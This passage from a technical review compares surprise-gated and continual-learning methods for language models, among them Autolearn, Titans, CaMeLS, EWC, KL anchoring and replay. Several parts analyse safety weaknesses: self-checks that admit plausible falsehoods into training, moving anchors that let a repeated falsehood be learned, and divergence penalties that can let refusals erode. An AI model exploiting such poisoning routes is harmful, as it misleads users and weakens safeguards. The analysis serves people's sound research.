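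In the second stage, the model writes questions and answers about each flagged passage, with more for more surprising passages. Some cover background facts, and others cover whether a particular mechanism is physically possible or what would follow if the passage were true. The model then judges each answer in a fresh prompt without the passage. A wrong background answer doesn't stop the chain, but a failure on a mechanism or a consequence does. The number of answers that passed is the passage's depth, k. The pairs that passed and the passage's own text become training material. If the chain broke, the program adds a note recording the model's uncertainty about the claim.

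The third stage trains an adapter on this material and uses the depth to set how strongly each item counts. It does so through AdamW, a standard training algorithm that scales each weight's step by a running average of its past squared slopes. A number called β₂ sets how far back the average reaches, and Autolearn lowers it as the depth grows:

β₂ = 0.999 × 0.999ᵏ.

The average covers about 1,000 steps at a depth of 0 and about 90 at a depth of 10, where β₂ is 0.989. Choi expects the shorter memory to let well-checked material change the weights more.

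The check kept no passages out of training. Each of the 19 false passages in this analysis passed at least one question and entered training. Choi excluded a twentieth because its topic overlapped with a familiar one. Thirteen of the 19 passed every question, compared with 14 of the 20 true passages. The average pass rate was 79% for the false passages and 82% for the true ones, so the two groups would have trained at almost the same strength. The result also varied by chance. One real discovery passed one of two questions in one run and all 18 in another.

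This failure is understandable because a plausible falsehood agrees with most of what the model learned in training, which is all the model can check it against. Choi accepts that a model with consistently wrong beliefs would approve errors that fit them. The false passages did no visible harm in this short experiment. On direct questions about them, accuracy was 42.1% before training, stayed there at the lowest learning rate, and averaged 50.5% at ten times that rate. These percentages are consistent with a test of 19 questions, in which case the rise is fewer than two questions.

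Autolearn's most striking result is that the chance of producing a correct new fact rose from 6% to 54%. This figure is for one of 21 questions, which asked what material researchers had grown a graphene semiconductor on (silicon carbide). Choi asked the model each question 50 times, with some randomness in its answers, and counted how often it was right. The table lists the eight questions with a statistically significant change. In the last two columns, "gating" means adjusting β₂.

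| Topic of the question | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Autolearn, gating off | Autolearn, gating on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphene semiconductor | 6% | 28% | 54% | 48% |
| Gene behind severe morning sickness | 28% | 16% | 80% | 60% |
| Surface area of a porous material | 52% | 92% | 84% | 86% |
| Number of neurons in the heart | 74% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Lightning | 6% | 8% | 12% | 24% |
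| Keratin in teeth | 100% | 90% | 68% | 72% |
| Recombinant vaccine | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Exascale computer | 92% | 100% | 78% | 78% |
| Mean of all 21 questions | 26.9% | 29.3% | 31.1% | 31.1% |

Mean accuracy across all 21 questions rose by only 4.2 points. Accuracy fell on the keratin, vaccine and exascale questions, although the model had just trained on the relevant passages and had previously answered two of the three correctly almost every time. Ordinary fine-tuning on the raw passages raised the mean to 29.3%. This differs from Autolearn's result by 1.8 points, which is about the size of the sampling error with 1,050 answers per condition. Autolearn did much better on a few facts that were new to the model, such as the morning-sickness gene, while ordinary fine-tuning was better at keeping what the model could already answer.

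Switching off the optimiser's gating changed almost nothing. The mean was the same, and the 54% came from the run without gating. Choi also divided the model's perplexity on a paraphrase of each passage by its perplexity on the original. This ratio rises when a model memorises wording, and it fell from 2.204 to about 2.10 with or without gating. Choi credits the question-and-answer format for both results and expects gating to matter in larger runs, but this has not been tested.

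The gate is also supposed to close once the model has learned a passage. After three rounds of training, only 4 of the 20 true passages had dropped below the threshold, so the other 16 would trigger training again at the next reading. Average surprisal on the true passages fell from 2.18 to 1.99 nats, and it fell even on text the model had never trained on, from 1.87 to 1.78. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the average on the true passages down to 0.62, but mostly by memorising the wording, so a gate that measures surprise at the wording closes fastest for a model that memorises. When Choi trained on the questions and answers alone, the model memorised least, but surprisal fell so little that the gate would keep flagging the same passages.

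### Storing first and training later

Mouchon's Surprise-Gated Memory, from June 2026, stores surprising examples when they arrive and trains on them later. Its first version classifies images. A frozen network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a small predictor tries to reconstruct that list from a partly masked image. If the reconstruction error passes a threshold, the program saves the list to an episodic store, a plain record of single examples, without changing any weights. From time to time the system enters a "sleep" phase, in which it trains a simple classifier on a mix of old and new stored examples.

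The mixing greatly improved accuracy on older objects. Mouchon presented 1,000 kinds of object in 50 batches of 20 and then tested the five oldest batches. With one frozen network, a classifier that trained on each batch in turn reached 65.8% accuracy, one with sleep phases reached 83.5%, and one trained on everything at once reached 84.4%. With another frozen network, whose output was harder to classify, the sleep phases raised accuracy from 25.9% to 77.2%. But when the system replayed only its five latest batches, accuracy with the first network fell to 41.2%, lower than with no replay. A deployed model that replays only recent surprises could lose older knowledge in the same way.

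The surprise gate itself contributed much less. Storing only surprising examples gave 84.2%, against 83.7% for storing everything, but each figure comes from a single run, so the difference means little. The gate did halve the storage. Delaying the training also lets a person or a program inspect and delete a stored example before it affects any weights, though these experiments don't measure that advantage. Autolearn, by contrast, has no way to undo an update.

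Surprise can also be used to choose which old examples a model trains on again. *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) trains on every new example, surprising or not, but uses surprisal to fill a replay buffer, a small store of old examples mixed into later training. The buffer holds 2% of the data, split equally between tasks, and keeps the sequences with the highest mean surprisal, whereas the usual method, reservoir sampling, keeps a random selection.

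The researchers trained T5, a small language model by current standards, on 15 datasets one after another and then tested it on all of them. Accuracy was 72.1% with the surprise buffer, 69.1% with reservoir sampling and 76.3% when the model trained on all the datasets together. On a shorter sequence of four datasets, the surprise buffer beat reservoir sampling by only 0.3 points.

Some of the three-point gain on 15 datasets came from giving each dataset an equal share of the buffer, which reservoir sampling doesn't do. Hazard and colleagues therefore also tested random selection with equal shares. With 300 stored sequences, selecting by surprise scored 73.0% and selecting at random scored 72.3%. With 1,500, the scores were 74.6% and 73.0%, and with 150, random selection did slightly better. Surprise itself added around one point, and only when the buffer was reasonably large. Hazard and colleagues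 acknowledge that two earlier comparisons, one in reinforcement learning and one with language models, found surprise worse than random storage.

The choice of unit made a larger difference. Ranking examples by the surprisal of the label alone reduced accuracy to 61.2%. The researchers suggest that the buffer filled up with a few surprising classes and left others out. Measuring surprise over the answer alone made sense for Metales and Grabenheinrich, who were judging claims, but it worked badly for selecting replay examples. Selecting surprising examples also favours mislabelled ones. SuRe also requires explicit task boundaries, so it would need changes before it could run on a stream of customer messages.

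### What the gates save and which errors never open them

As a rule of thumb, computing gradients takes twice as much work as reading the input, so a model that updates on a fraction f of its input does 1 + 2f times the work of one that only reads. TLM's gate reduced this factor from 3 to 2.91 when the model learned before answering and to 1.61 when it learned while answering. In the second case, 70% fewer gradient computations reduced the total work by 46%, not counting the work of writing the answers. A gate that admitted 5% of messages would reduce the factor to 1.1.

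Autolearn's gate skipped a third of the test passages, but the model used up much of the computation this saved by writing and checking about nine question-answer pairs for each remaining passage. Choi expects the gate to flag a much smaller share of ordinary documents. SuRe skips no updates, and it has to read every dataset an extra time to rank the examples.

| Design | What a high error leads to | Measured or expected saving | What it misses or lets in |
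|---|---|---|---|
| Passive-aggressive | An immediate step on one example | No step once the margin is met | False labels, which cause the largest steps |
| Drift detector | Retraining on recent data | No updates between alarms | Single corrections and changes that affect few inputs |
| TLM | A training step on the question | 5% to 70% of gradient computations | Wrong answers to ordinary questions |
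| Autolearn | Self-checking, then training | A third of the test passages, less the cost of checking | Plausible falsehoods |
| Surprise-Gated Memory | Storage, with training later | About half the storage | New facts about familiar things |
| SuRe | A place in the replay buffer | None | Typical examples, which it seldom replays |

A confident error is a wrong answer to which the model gives a high probability, and it may never open a gate that relies on incoming text. Suppose that a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95. A customer asks the question, reads the answer and leaves. The question was easy to predict, so TLM's gate stays shut, and training on the question wouldn't have supplied the right answer anyway. Another customer pastes in an article that contains the same mistake. The wrong answer has a surprisal of only 0.05 nats, so the gate stays shut, just as it would for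 a fact the model had already learned. Only a text with the right answer would be surprising, at 3 nats or more for that one token, and such a text may never arrive. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the language model doesn't receive the correct answer as a label. The passive-aggressive classifier avoids the problem because it receives the correct label after every prediction, so its most confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

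A correction can fail even if somebody sends one. It may be a single figure in a long message, where averaging the error over the whole message hides it. If it does open the gate, it may still fail a consistency check, because a true correction of a confident error contradicts the model's own answer. Autolearn's self-check tests the correction against the belief it should replace. Metales and Grabenheinrich's gate holds back the claims that conflict most sharply with the original model's preferred answer, and these will include corrections of its most confident errors.

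Using the model's own confidence doesn't solve the problem either. In a second system, Mouchon tested whether a model that handles text and images could tell 15 concepts that the system had learned from 15 that it had not. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The model's stated confidence scored 0.618. The probability it gave to "yes, I know" scored 0.292, worse than guessing, because it answered "yes" for invented concepts. A separate detector that compared each concept with the stored ones scored 0.966. The test favours the detector, since the "known" concepts were the ones in the memory it searched. Even so, the model's low scores are a reason not to use its own confidence to choose what it still has to learn.

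Mouchon's system accepts corrections without relying on surprise. When a user writes that Mont Blanc is 4,806 metres high, and the model's training favours 4,810, the system uses a short prompt to have the model judge whether the message states a fact worth remembering. If so, the program stores the fact and later adds it to the prompt with an instruction to prefer it over the model's default answer. Two models gave the corrected answer in all three test cases with this method, while without it each got two right and went back to the old height for the mountain. Three cases are very few, and the method accepts false corrections as readily as true ones. It also misses errors that no user mentions, which a developer has to find by testing the model on questions whose answers are already known from another source.

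## Letting surprise set the size of the update

With a threshold, only sufficiently surprising inputs change the weights. Other designs let every input change the weights, with larger errors causing larger changes. Ordinary gradient steps already do this to some extent, so the simplest such design is a model that keeps training on whatever it reads, without a gate.

### Training on the text just read

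In dynamic evaluation, a model predicts a segment of text, records its loss, and takes a gradient step on that segment before it reads the next one, so no segment is scored after the model has trained on it. Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues used the idea in 2010 with a small recurrent network, and Ben Krause and colleagues developed it further from 2018. They later cut a larger model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 18.3 to 16.4, according to Saka's *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026).

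Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, tried the method on models of 150 million to 1 billion weights. They joined 100 old books into one sequence of 11.8 million tokens. In a typical run, the frozen model's total loss on the sequence was 26.73 million nats. The total was 26.38 million for a model that kept its updates from book to book, and 26.20 million for one that went back to its original weights at the start of each book. Keeping the updates lost about a third of the benefit, 0.18 million nats out of 0.53 million. Just after a new book began, the model that had specialised in the previous books often predicted worse than the frozen model. For a deployed model that kept every update, each new customer would be a similar change.

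Saka, of Judicial Mind, repeated the experiment on current open models. After every 128 tokens, the model took one gradient step on a small part of its weights, which returned to their original values at the end of the document. On 20 books, a model with 1.7 billion weights had a loss of 3.093 with a context of about 2,000 tokens and 3.091 with a context of 32,000. With the short context and the updates, its loss was 2.922. The model clearly learned something from the updates that it did not get from a longer context.

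They taught mostly vocabulary and style. In a test of recalling items hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens, a model with 4 billion weights scored 84% at the end with the whole text in view. With only the second half in view, it scored 32%, and 31% when it also trained on the whole text before answering. Saka found the same across eight benchmarks.

Saka also multiplied the learning rate by a function of surprise, so that surprising text changed the weights more than a plain gradient step would. In court opinions, the most surprising tokens were docket numbers. Scaling by surprise lowered the loss by 0.144 nats per token, compared with 0.171 for a constant rate. The multiplier averaged about one half, and Saka's other results imply a gain of about 0.14 for a constant rate half as large, which is enough to explain the difference. Scaling by surprise therefore did no better than taking smaller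 steps everywhere.

### Learning which surprises should count

A docket number is an extreme case of a common problem, which is that the most surprising tokens are often not the most useful to learn. *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models* (Hu, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The UK Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak. Next year...". "Rishi" may be only mildly surprising to an out-of-date model, since Sunak was a well-known politician before he took office. "Next" always gets a low probability, because a new sentence can begin with almost anything. If the model gave "Rishi" a probability of 0.37 and "Next" a probability of 0.01, the gradient on the logits would be about 1.6 times as large for "Next", although only "Rishi" gives the model new information.

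The researchers think this is why their models learned so little from plain online fine-tuning. They trained language models on streams of more than a thousand articles or paragraphs, then tested them with questions about the text. Even with a carefully chosen learning rate and extra training in answering questions, the models hardly improved, and one with 1.3 billion weights got worse.

Their method, CaMeLS, adds a small second model that reads each document and gives every token a multiplier. The update becomes

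change in weights = −learning rate × Σ (multiplier × gradient),

where the sum runs over the tokens. A token that the main model already predicts well still has almost no effect, but a surprising token now counts only if the second model rates it as important.

To train the second model, the researchers had it output multipliers for a document, then used those multipliers in one gradient step on a small language model. They then asked the updated language model a question about the document and adjusted the second model to make the correct answer more probable. A further loss term penalised multipliers that changed the language model's predictions on unrelated web text.

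The second model learned to make a nearly yes-or-no decision. Nearly 20% of its multipliers were above 200 and about 80% were below 1, and rounding each one to one of two values reduced the benefit only slightly. Names and numbers got high multipliers most often. But when the researchers gave every token the average multiplier for its part of speech, the benefit disappeared, so the model must have been using the context.

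CaMeLS improved question answering on all three datasets, and multipliers learned with a model of 82 million weights also worked for one with 2.7 billion. In a run of 3,000 articles, a model using CaMeLS improved gradually, while one using plain fine-tuning got gradually worse. Further practice at answering questions reversed some of that decline, so part of it came from forgetting how to answer them. The main drawback of CaMeLS is that its training data must pair documents with questions and correct answers. The researchers also didn't test whether multipliers learned on one kind of document work on another.

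### How Titans turns an error into a memory

CaMeLS changes the whole model, whereas a test-time training layer changes only a small network inside it, training that network on the text as the model reads. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) extends this idea with a memory that has its own measures of present and past surprise.

For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. The key works like a label, and the value is the content to store under it. The memory M tries to produce the value when it receives the key, and its loss is the squared error:

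loss = ‖M(k) − v‖².

The gradient of this loss is the momentary surprise. Used alone, it could shrink soon after a startling event, and the memory would then miss the details that follow. Titans therefore carries over some of the previous step as past surprise. With S for the combined surprise, the updates are

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t × gradient,

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t.

The learning rate θ sets the effect of the present surprise, η sets how much of the past surprise carries over, and the forgetting gate α sets how much of the old memory fades. During ordinary training, the model learns to compute all three from the current token. It can set η near 0 to drop the past surprise when the subject changes, or set α near 1 to erase the memory. To recall information, it computes a query and passes it through the memory without updating the memory.

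A memory with a single number shows how the terms interact. Suppose the key is always 1, so the memory's prediction is simply M and the gradient is 2(M − v). Let M and S start at 0, with θ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1. If the first value is 1, the gradient is −2, so S becomes 0.2 and M becomes 0.2. The second step depends on the next value:

| Second value | Gradient | S after the step | M after the step |
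|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as before | −1.6 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 0.2, exactly as predicted | 0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 5, far from the prediction | −9.6 | 1.06 | 1.24 |

If the value of 1 returns, the memory moves closer to it. If the next value is 0.2 instead, it causes no momentary surprise, but half of the first step carries over, so the memory still moves and its prediction for that value gets worse. A value of 5 moves the memory more than four times as far as the repeated 1. A wildly wrong value therefore moves the memory the most, unless the model has learned to lower θ for it. A real memory has many weights and distinguishes between keys, so it can hold different values with less interference than this one.

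Behrouz and colleagues tested models of 170 million to 760 million weights. They report that Titans handled texts of more than 2 million tokens and beat standard models with the same context window, which use attention to look back at earlier tokens in that window. Behrouz's team had released no code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own version for *Titans Revisited*. In a film recommendation test, the memory raised the average ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, while a standard attention-based model scored 0.45. Across their small-scale tests, the memory reliably helped a model that had to process its input in short chunks, but the complete design did not always beat the standard model.

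### What the successors change

Each test-time training layer, like the memory in Titans, learns to reproduce vectors inside the network. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) instead updates the weights using the model's error on the next token. It also changes the earlier training to look for weights that predict well after updates on the text, rather than before them. In a toy network without attention, updates barely helped when the starting weights came from ordinary training, but with weights trained in this way the network did almost as well as one with full attention. Saka's models were not trained this way, which may be why their updates stored so little of the content.

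The full version updates one block in each layer of the last quarter of the network, and each of these layers also has a second, fixed block to protect earlier knowledge. It takes one step per 1,000 tokens, because a step based on a single token can go badly wrong by chance. Averaging over these tokens makes the updates more stable, but each surprising token contributes only a thousandth of the average. In models with 3 billion weights, the method made as good use of longer texts as full attention did, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times as fast.

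*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes Hope, a design whose memory produces its own target values and learning rates, so the way it learns also changes as it processes tokens. The blocks that update at different speeds follow this memory. A block with a 1,000-token interval adds up the gradients from that interval and applies them in one step. Surprise still affects the size of that step, but the step happens on a fixed schedule.

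Some released open models already have a simpler form of fast weights. In Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, three of every four blocks keep a small memory that they correct after each token. Saka's gradient steps lowered these models' loss by less than 1%, compared with 5% to 8% for models that use standard attention throughout. Saka concludes that the built-in memory already provides most of the benefit that the gradient steps would add. This is consistent with the mathematics, since correcting such a memory is itself a kind of gradient step, but the two groups of models may also differ in other ways.

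### Which changes last

| Design | What changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic evaluation | All or part of the model | Until a reset, or indefinitely without one |
| CaMeLS | The whole model | Through the whole stream of documents |
| Titans and test-time training layers | A memory inside the model | Until the input ends |
| End-to-end test-time training | Blocks in the last quarter of the network | Until the input ends |
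| Hope | Blocks with different speeds | Depends on the block and the variant |

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues say that what a model learns through test-time training "does not persist once the current context is removed". This reset removes much of the long-term risk. A false statement that produces a huge gradient can distort the rest of a conversation, and might weaken the model's refusals there, but it doesn't carry over to the next conversation. The reset also discards every useful correction, so these designs offer a longer or less compute-intensive working memory rather than a model that improves over months of use.

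### A retracted result and the problem of early text

Fast weights have a limited size, and later text can overwrite exact details such as a code. SR-TTT, a 2026 design, adds a separate store for surprising tokens, meant to prevent this. Only tokens above a surprise threshold enter the store, while the fast weights update regardless. According to the first version of the paper, the store raised a small model's success rate at finding codes hidden in 2,048-token texts by 23 percentage points for codes in the middle of the text and by 20 points for those three-quarters of the way through.

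Swamynathan later retracted both results after finding an indexing error. The program checked the prediction made just after the answer token, when the model had already read that token and only had to copy it, instead of the prediction made just before. To confirm the error, Swamynathan trained a model on texts that didn't contain the answers. It reached 100% accuracy within 100 training steps under the faulty test but stayed at chance under a correct one.

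Later tokens also leaked into the model's predictions. The store took in surprising tokens from the entire text, including the answer, before the model made its first prediction, so changing only the last eight tokens altered the output at the first position. The fast weights had a similar leak, because they trained on each 64-token window before the model made predictions within it. The comparison behind the 23-point gain was also weak. The model succeeded in 10 of 30 trials with the store and 3 of 30 without it, but the two sets of trials used different samples, and the model without the store had its memory wiped between chunks.

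Swamynathan fixed these errors and tested three models, one without the store and two with it, on 750 texts each. None reproduced the full code in any of the 2,250 trials. Forcing the code into the store didn't help, as neither version succeeded in 450 trials. The store looked up its contents without using their positions, so it had no good way to put eight similar digits in order.

The repaired experiments also measured the burn-in problem, in which an important token early in a text doesn't stand out because the fast weights haven't adapted yet. The filter stored only 0% to 1% of the code's tokens when the code appeared a tenth of the way through, compared with 49% to 66% when it appeared in the middle of the longer texts. Definitions and user instructions often come early in a text, which is also the part that a model with a short attention window loses first.

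Swamynathan suggests that Titans may have the same bias, because its gradient also grows with the reconstruction error. This is a conjecture, and the experiments used models of only 15.8 million weights, with one training run each and one kind of code. Titans has no threshold to keep early tokens out. If the bias does affect it, early tokens would probably all cause large updates, so an important one would get no special treatment before later text began to overwrite it.

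### What a lasting memory would need

Keeping the fast weights between texts may not solve the burn-in problem, even though the weights would no longer start unadapted. In the experiment by Rannen-Triki and colleagues, weights that had adapted to earlier books often made the opening of the next one harder to predict. A model with a lasting memory would need a way to detect a change of subject, and the researchers list automatic detection of reset points as future work.

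The rest of the network would also have to keep working with a memory that has changed greatly. Di Nepi and colleagues tested this by freezing their version of Titans and updating only the memory on news articles. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more training it slowly fell. They suspect that the frozen layers kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the memory. Tandon and colleagues avoid this mismatch by training the model to work with its own updates, but only those it makes within one text. CaMeLS goes somewhat further, since each round of its training usually starts from the weights the last one left, with a return to the original model every four rounds.

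If the forgetting gate α is 0.001 for each token, half of a stored item is gone after about 700 tokens and less than 0.01% is left after 10,000. To keep half of it for a million tokens, α would have to average less than one in a million. A false item would then last as long as a true one, and the memory would have little room for anything new.

*Language Models Need Sleep*, the two-phase method from earlier in 2026, instead copies the contents of fast weights into new permanent ones. Saka's experiments show the risks of writing facts directly into permanent weights. A single gradient step on a fact stored almost nothing. After 20 passes, the model could always complete the original sentence but answered a rephrased question correctly only half the time. Saka then wrote 30 facts, one after another, into a model with 4 billion weights. The model recalled 23% of them when the questions were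 reworded, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Saka attributes 24 of the 38 lost points to answers in the wrong format and 14 to worse reasoning. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

Another method did far less harm. Saka gave a model a rule in its prompt, recorded how it judged a set of examples, and trained it to make the same judgements without the prompt. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1, a model with 8 billion weights scored 0.83 after this training, compared with 0.84 with the rule in its prompt. In a related test, this kind of training moved the weights further than training on the 30 facts had, yet the GSM8K score changed by at most 1.5 points. What the model trained on mattered more than how far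 its weights moved. However, these were simple rules about three numbers, and Saka did not use surprise to choose them. When the model had to work out the rule by asking questions, it found the right one in 80% of games, so in the other 20% it would be trained on a wrong rule.

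## Keeping the weights close to the released model, and what it costs

When Saka wrote 30 facts into a model's permanent weights, the model's score on school maths problems fell by 38 points. Lasting updates therefore need some limit on their side effects. Stability regularisation is a penalty or constraint that keeps the updated model's weights or outputs close to those of a reference model, called the anchor. The anchor can be the released model or a later version of it, and over many updates the choice of anchor can matter more than the strength of the penalty.

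### One weight with two pulls

Take a model with a single weight w. The developer released it at w₀ = 0, but the value w* = 1 would fit the new data best. With a distance penalty, training minimises

(a/2)(w − w*)² + (λF/2)(w − w₀)²,

where a sets how steeply the loss on the new data rises away from w*, F measures how much the old behaviour depends on this weight, and λ is a strength that the developer picks. The slope of this sum is zero at

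w = (a w* + λF w₀) / (a + λF),

which is a weighted average of the new optimum and the anchor. If a and λF are equal, the model moves halfway. If λF is nine times a, it moves a tenth of the way.

Now suppose the same data keep arriving and the developer repeats the update. The table shows how far the weight has moved towards w* after different numbers of rounds.

| Rounds | Anchor stays at the release, λF = a | Anchor moves to the latest version, λF = a | Anchor moves to the latest version, λF = 9a |
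|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 19% |
| 5 | 50% | 96.9% | 41% |
| 10 | 50% | 99.9% | 65% |
| 50 | 50% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

With a moving anchor, the penalty keeps the weight change in each round small but doesn't limit the total. This helps if the data are correct, because the model eventually learns them, but it also lets the model learn a repeated falsehood. A fixed anchor stops the model halfway to learning either one.

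### Deciding which weights to hold

The simplest distance penalty sets F to 1 for every weight. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) tested it on a small network that learned to read handwritten digits, then the same digits with their pixels shuffled in a fixed way, then with a second fixed shuffle. The penalty preserved much of the network's performance on the first task but left it too little freedom to learn the second properly.

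Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), gives each weight its own stiffness. The loss becomes

new loss + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (w_i − anchor_i)²,

where F_i is the Fisher information for weight i. In practice, that is the average squared slope of the log-probability with respect to that weight, measured on old data. A weight that hardly affects the old answers has an F near zero and can move freely. With EWC the network learned the new digit tasks without losing the first. On ten Atari games, plain training never mastered more than one game at a time, while EWC let one network learn several.

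EWC can still leave important weights unprotected. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace some of its failures to vanishing gradients. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the squared gradient on its output scores is at most 0.0002. At a probability of 0.5, it is at least 0.25, over a thousand times larger. When a developer computes F from the correct answers, the knowledge behind the model's most confident predictions may therefore get the least protection. To remedy this, Liu and Chang reverse the sign of the scores while computing F. They also find that one popular variant of EWC restrains weights that were unimportant for the old tasks.

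EWC needs an anchor value and an F for every weight. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and the anchors and F values add another 32. Estimating F also requires a pass over old data. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) instead reuses a running average of squared gradients that the training software already keeps, and reports slightly better results in three tests.

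A larger drawback appears after many updates. *SLE-FNO* (2026), a paper on networks for physical simulation, notes that EWC adds a penalty for each past task and that large penalties slow later learning. *NORACL* (2026) derives how a fixed-size network is divided between old and new information as these penalties add up. In the one-weight case, if the released model and every later task each contribute a stiffness of a, the first update moves halfway to its optimum but the 99th moves only 1% of the way. This growing stiffness doesn't stop drift if the anchor moves, since ten repetitions of the same data would still cover 91% of the distance to that data's optimum.

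### Comparing outputs instead of weights

The same change in a weight can alter many answers or none, so a developer may prefer to compare what the two models predict. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ_i released_i × ln(released_i / updated_i),

where released_i and updated_i are the probabilities that the two models give to token i. It is zero if the predictions match. The developer runs both models on some anchor text and adds λ times the average divergence to the loss. The weights can then move anywhere that leaves these predictions alone.

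This penalty limits changes only in behavior that the anchor text elicits. If the text contains no Manchu, the model can lose its Manchu without being penalized, and if it contains no harmful requests, the model can likewise stop refusing them. The penalty also requires an extra run of the anchor model. Storing the anchor's predictions avoids that run, but with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, they take up roughly 300 kilobytes per position at two bytes per probability, or 300 gigabytes for a million tokens of text.

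Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide the best evidence for monitoring outputs in *RL's Razor*. They trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it on digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. They varied the training method and its settings to see which measurement best predicted the forgetting. KL divergence from the original model, measured on the *new* task, explained 96% of the variation. Total weight change explained 34%, and weight change scaled by Fisher information, which is close to what EWC penalises, explained 58%.

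In language models with 3 billion weights, the same divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting. Divergence on the new task looks like a helpful warning sign that can be measured without old data, but a developer couldn't rely on it alone.

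Shenfeld and colleagues also compared two ways of teaching the same task. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on answers from elsewhere, while reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards the correct ones. At equal skill on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting. The researchers attribute this to the model learning from its own answers, which keeps its outputs close to the original ones. In the small network, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers picked the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions.

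### Confining the update to part of the model

LoRA restrains a model less than its small number of trained weights suggests. It leaves the original weights intact, but the product of its two thin matrices can be as large as training makes it, and that product affects every input. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) ran a test that resembles deployment. They taught models with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, with each gradient step using only paraphrases of a single fact. Performance on NaturalQuestions, a set of unrelated questions, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and 71% with LoRA.

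Their own method caused a fall of only 11% and taught the facts at least as well. It replaces one block of the network with a memory of a million slots, of which each token reads a few dozen. A first version that updated every slot it read still forgot a lot, because some slots help with grammar or other general purposes. The researchers therefore score each slot by

(share of this batch's reads) × ln[ / (background batches that read the slot + 1)],

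and update only the 500 highest. The background is 1,000 batches of ordinary web text. A slot that takes 3% of the reads but appears in all 1,000 background batches scores zero. One that takes 1% and appears in nine of them scores 0.046, so it gets the update.

Later work suggests that the method forgets less partly because it learns less. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt it in a model with half a billion weights and trained it on medical exam questions. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points, and scores on two measures of forgetting stayed within about a point of the original model's. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised exam accuracy more but also caused more forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) tried another way to score the memory slots and found that the balance between learning and forgetting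 depended on the task. A developer would also have to build the memory into the model before release, or add and train it afterwards.

### Replay, averaging and a hundred updates in a row

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan thinks catastrophic forgetting is less of a problem than it used to be, because large models have spare capacity and developers have LoRA and replay. She adds that LoRA and several other current remedies are designed for a single step and don't accumulate.

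Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, tested what happens over many steps. They gave a model with 4 billion weights 100 sets of questions and answers in turn, 50 or 100 questions per set, and then asked it all of them again. One collection paired random codes, another held invented facts, and a third held real questions that the model had failed before training. The researchers tried four restraints alone and in every combination:

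- a weight penalty similar to EWC
- a divergence penalty on the new questions, with the previous version as the anchor
- replay
- merging each adapter into the model and starting a fresh one

Before training on each new set of examples, the previous version of the model generates up to 300 examples for replay, and training mixes them with the new ones. This avoids storing customers' old messages, but the model may train on its own mistakes. Replaying one batch for each new batch roughly doubles the training work. Lin and colleagues point out that replaying stored text instead requires a collection that keeps growing as the model gains experience.

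| | Random codes | Invented facts | Real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall after 100 sets, best single restraint | 4.2% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Recall after 100 sets, best combination | 23.2% | 41.8% | 54.8% |
| Sets until recall halves, no restraint | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sets until recall halves, best single restraint | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Sets until recall halves, best combination | 19 | 32 | 44 |

With only a shared LoRA adapter as a restraint, the model recalled an average of 1.2% at the end. Of the four restraints, replay was the most effective on its own and the weight penalty was the least. With all four together, average recall reached 34.9%. Replay and merging strengthened each other's effects the most. On real questions, their separate gains added up to 13.9 points, but using both gained 46.9 points.

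The weight penalty is poorly suited to merging, because the positions it protects mean something different in each fresh adapter. Combining the two reduced recall of the random codes but not of the other collections.

These results are the most relevant to a long run of updates, and they aren't encouraging. Even with the best combination, the model forgot the answers to nearly half of the real questions, although the test was made easier by repeating the training questions word for word. Every method, including the ones with the best recall, also lost substantial accuracy on general tests of maths and knowledge. All the anchors moved after each set, so none of them held the model to its original abilities.

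Averaging is another way to slow the model down. The system trains a fast copy of the weights and serves a slow copy,

slow = β × slow + (1 − β) × fast,

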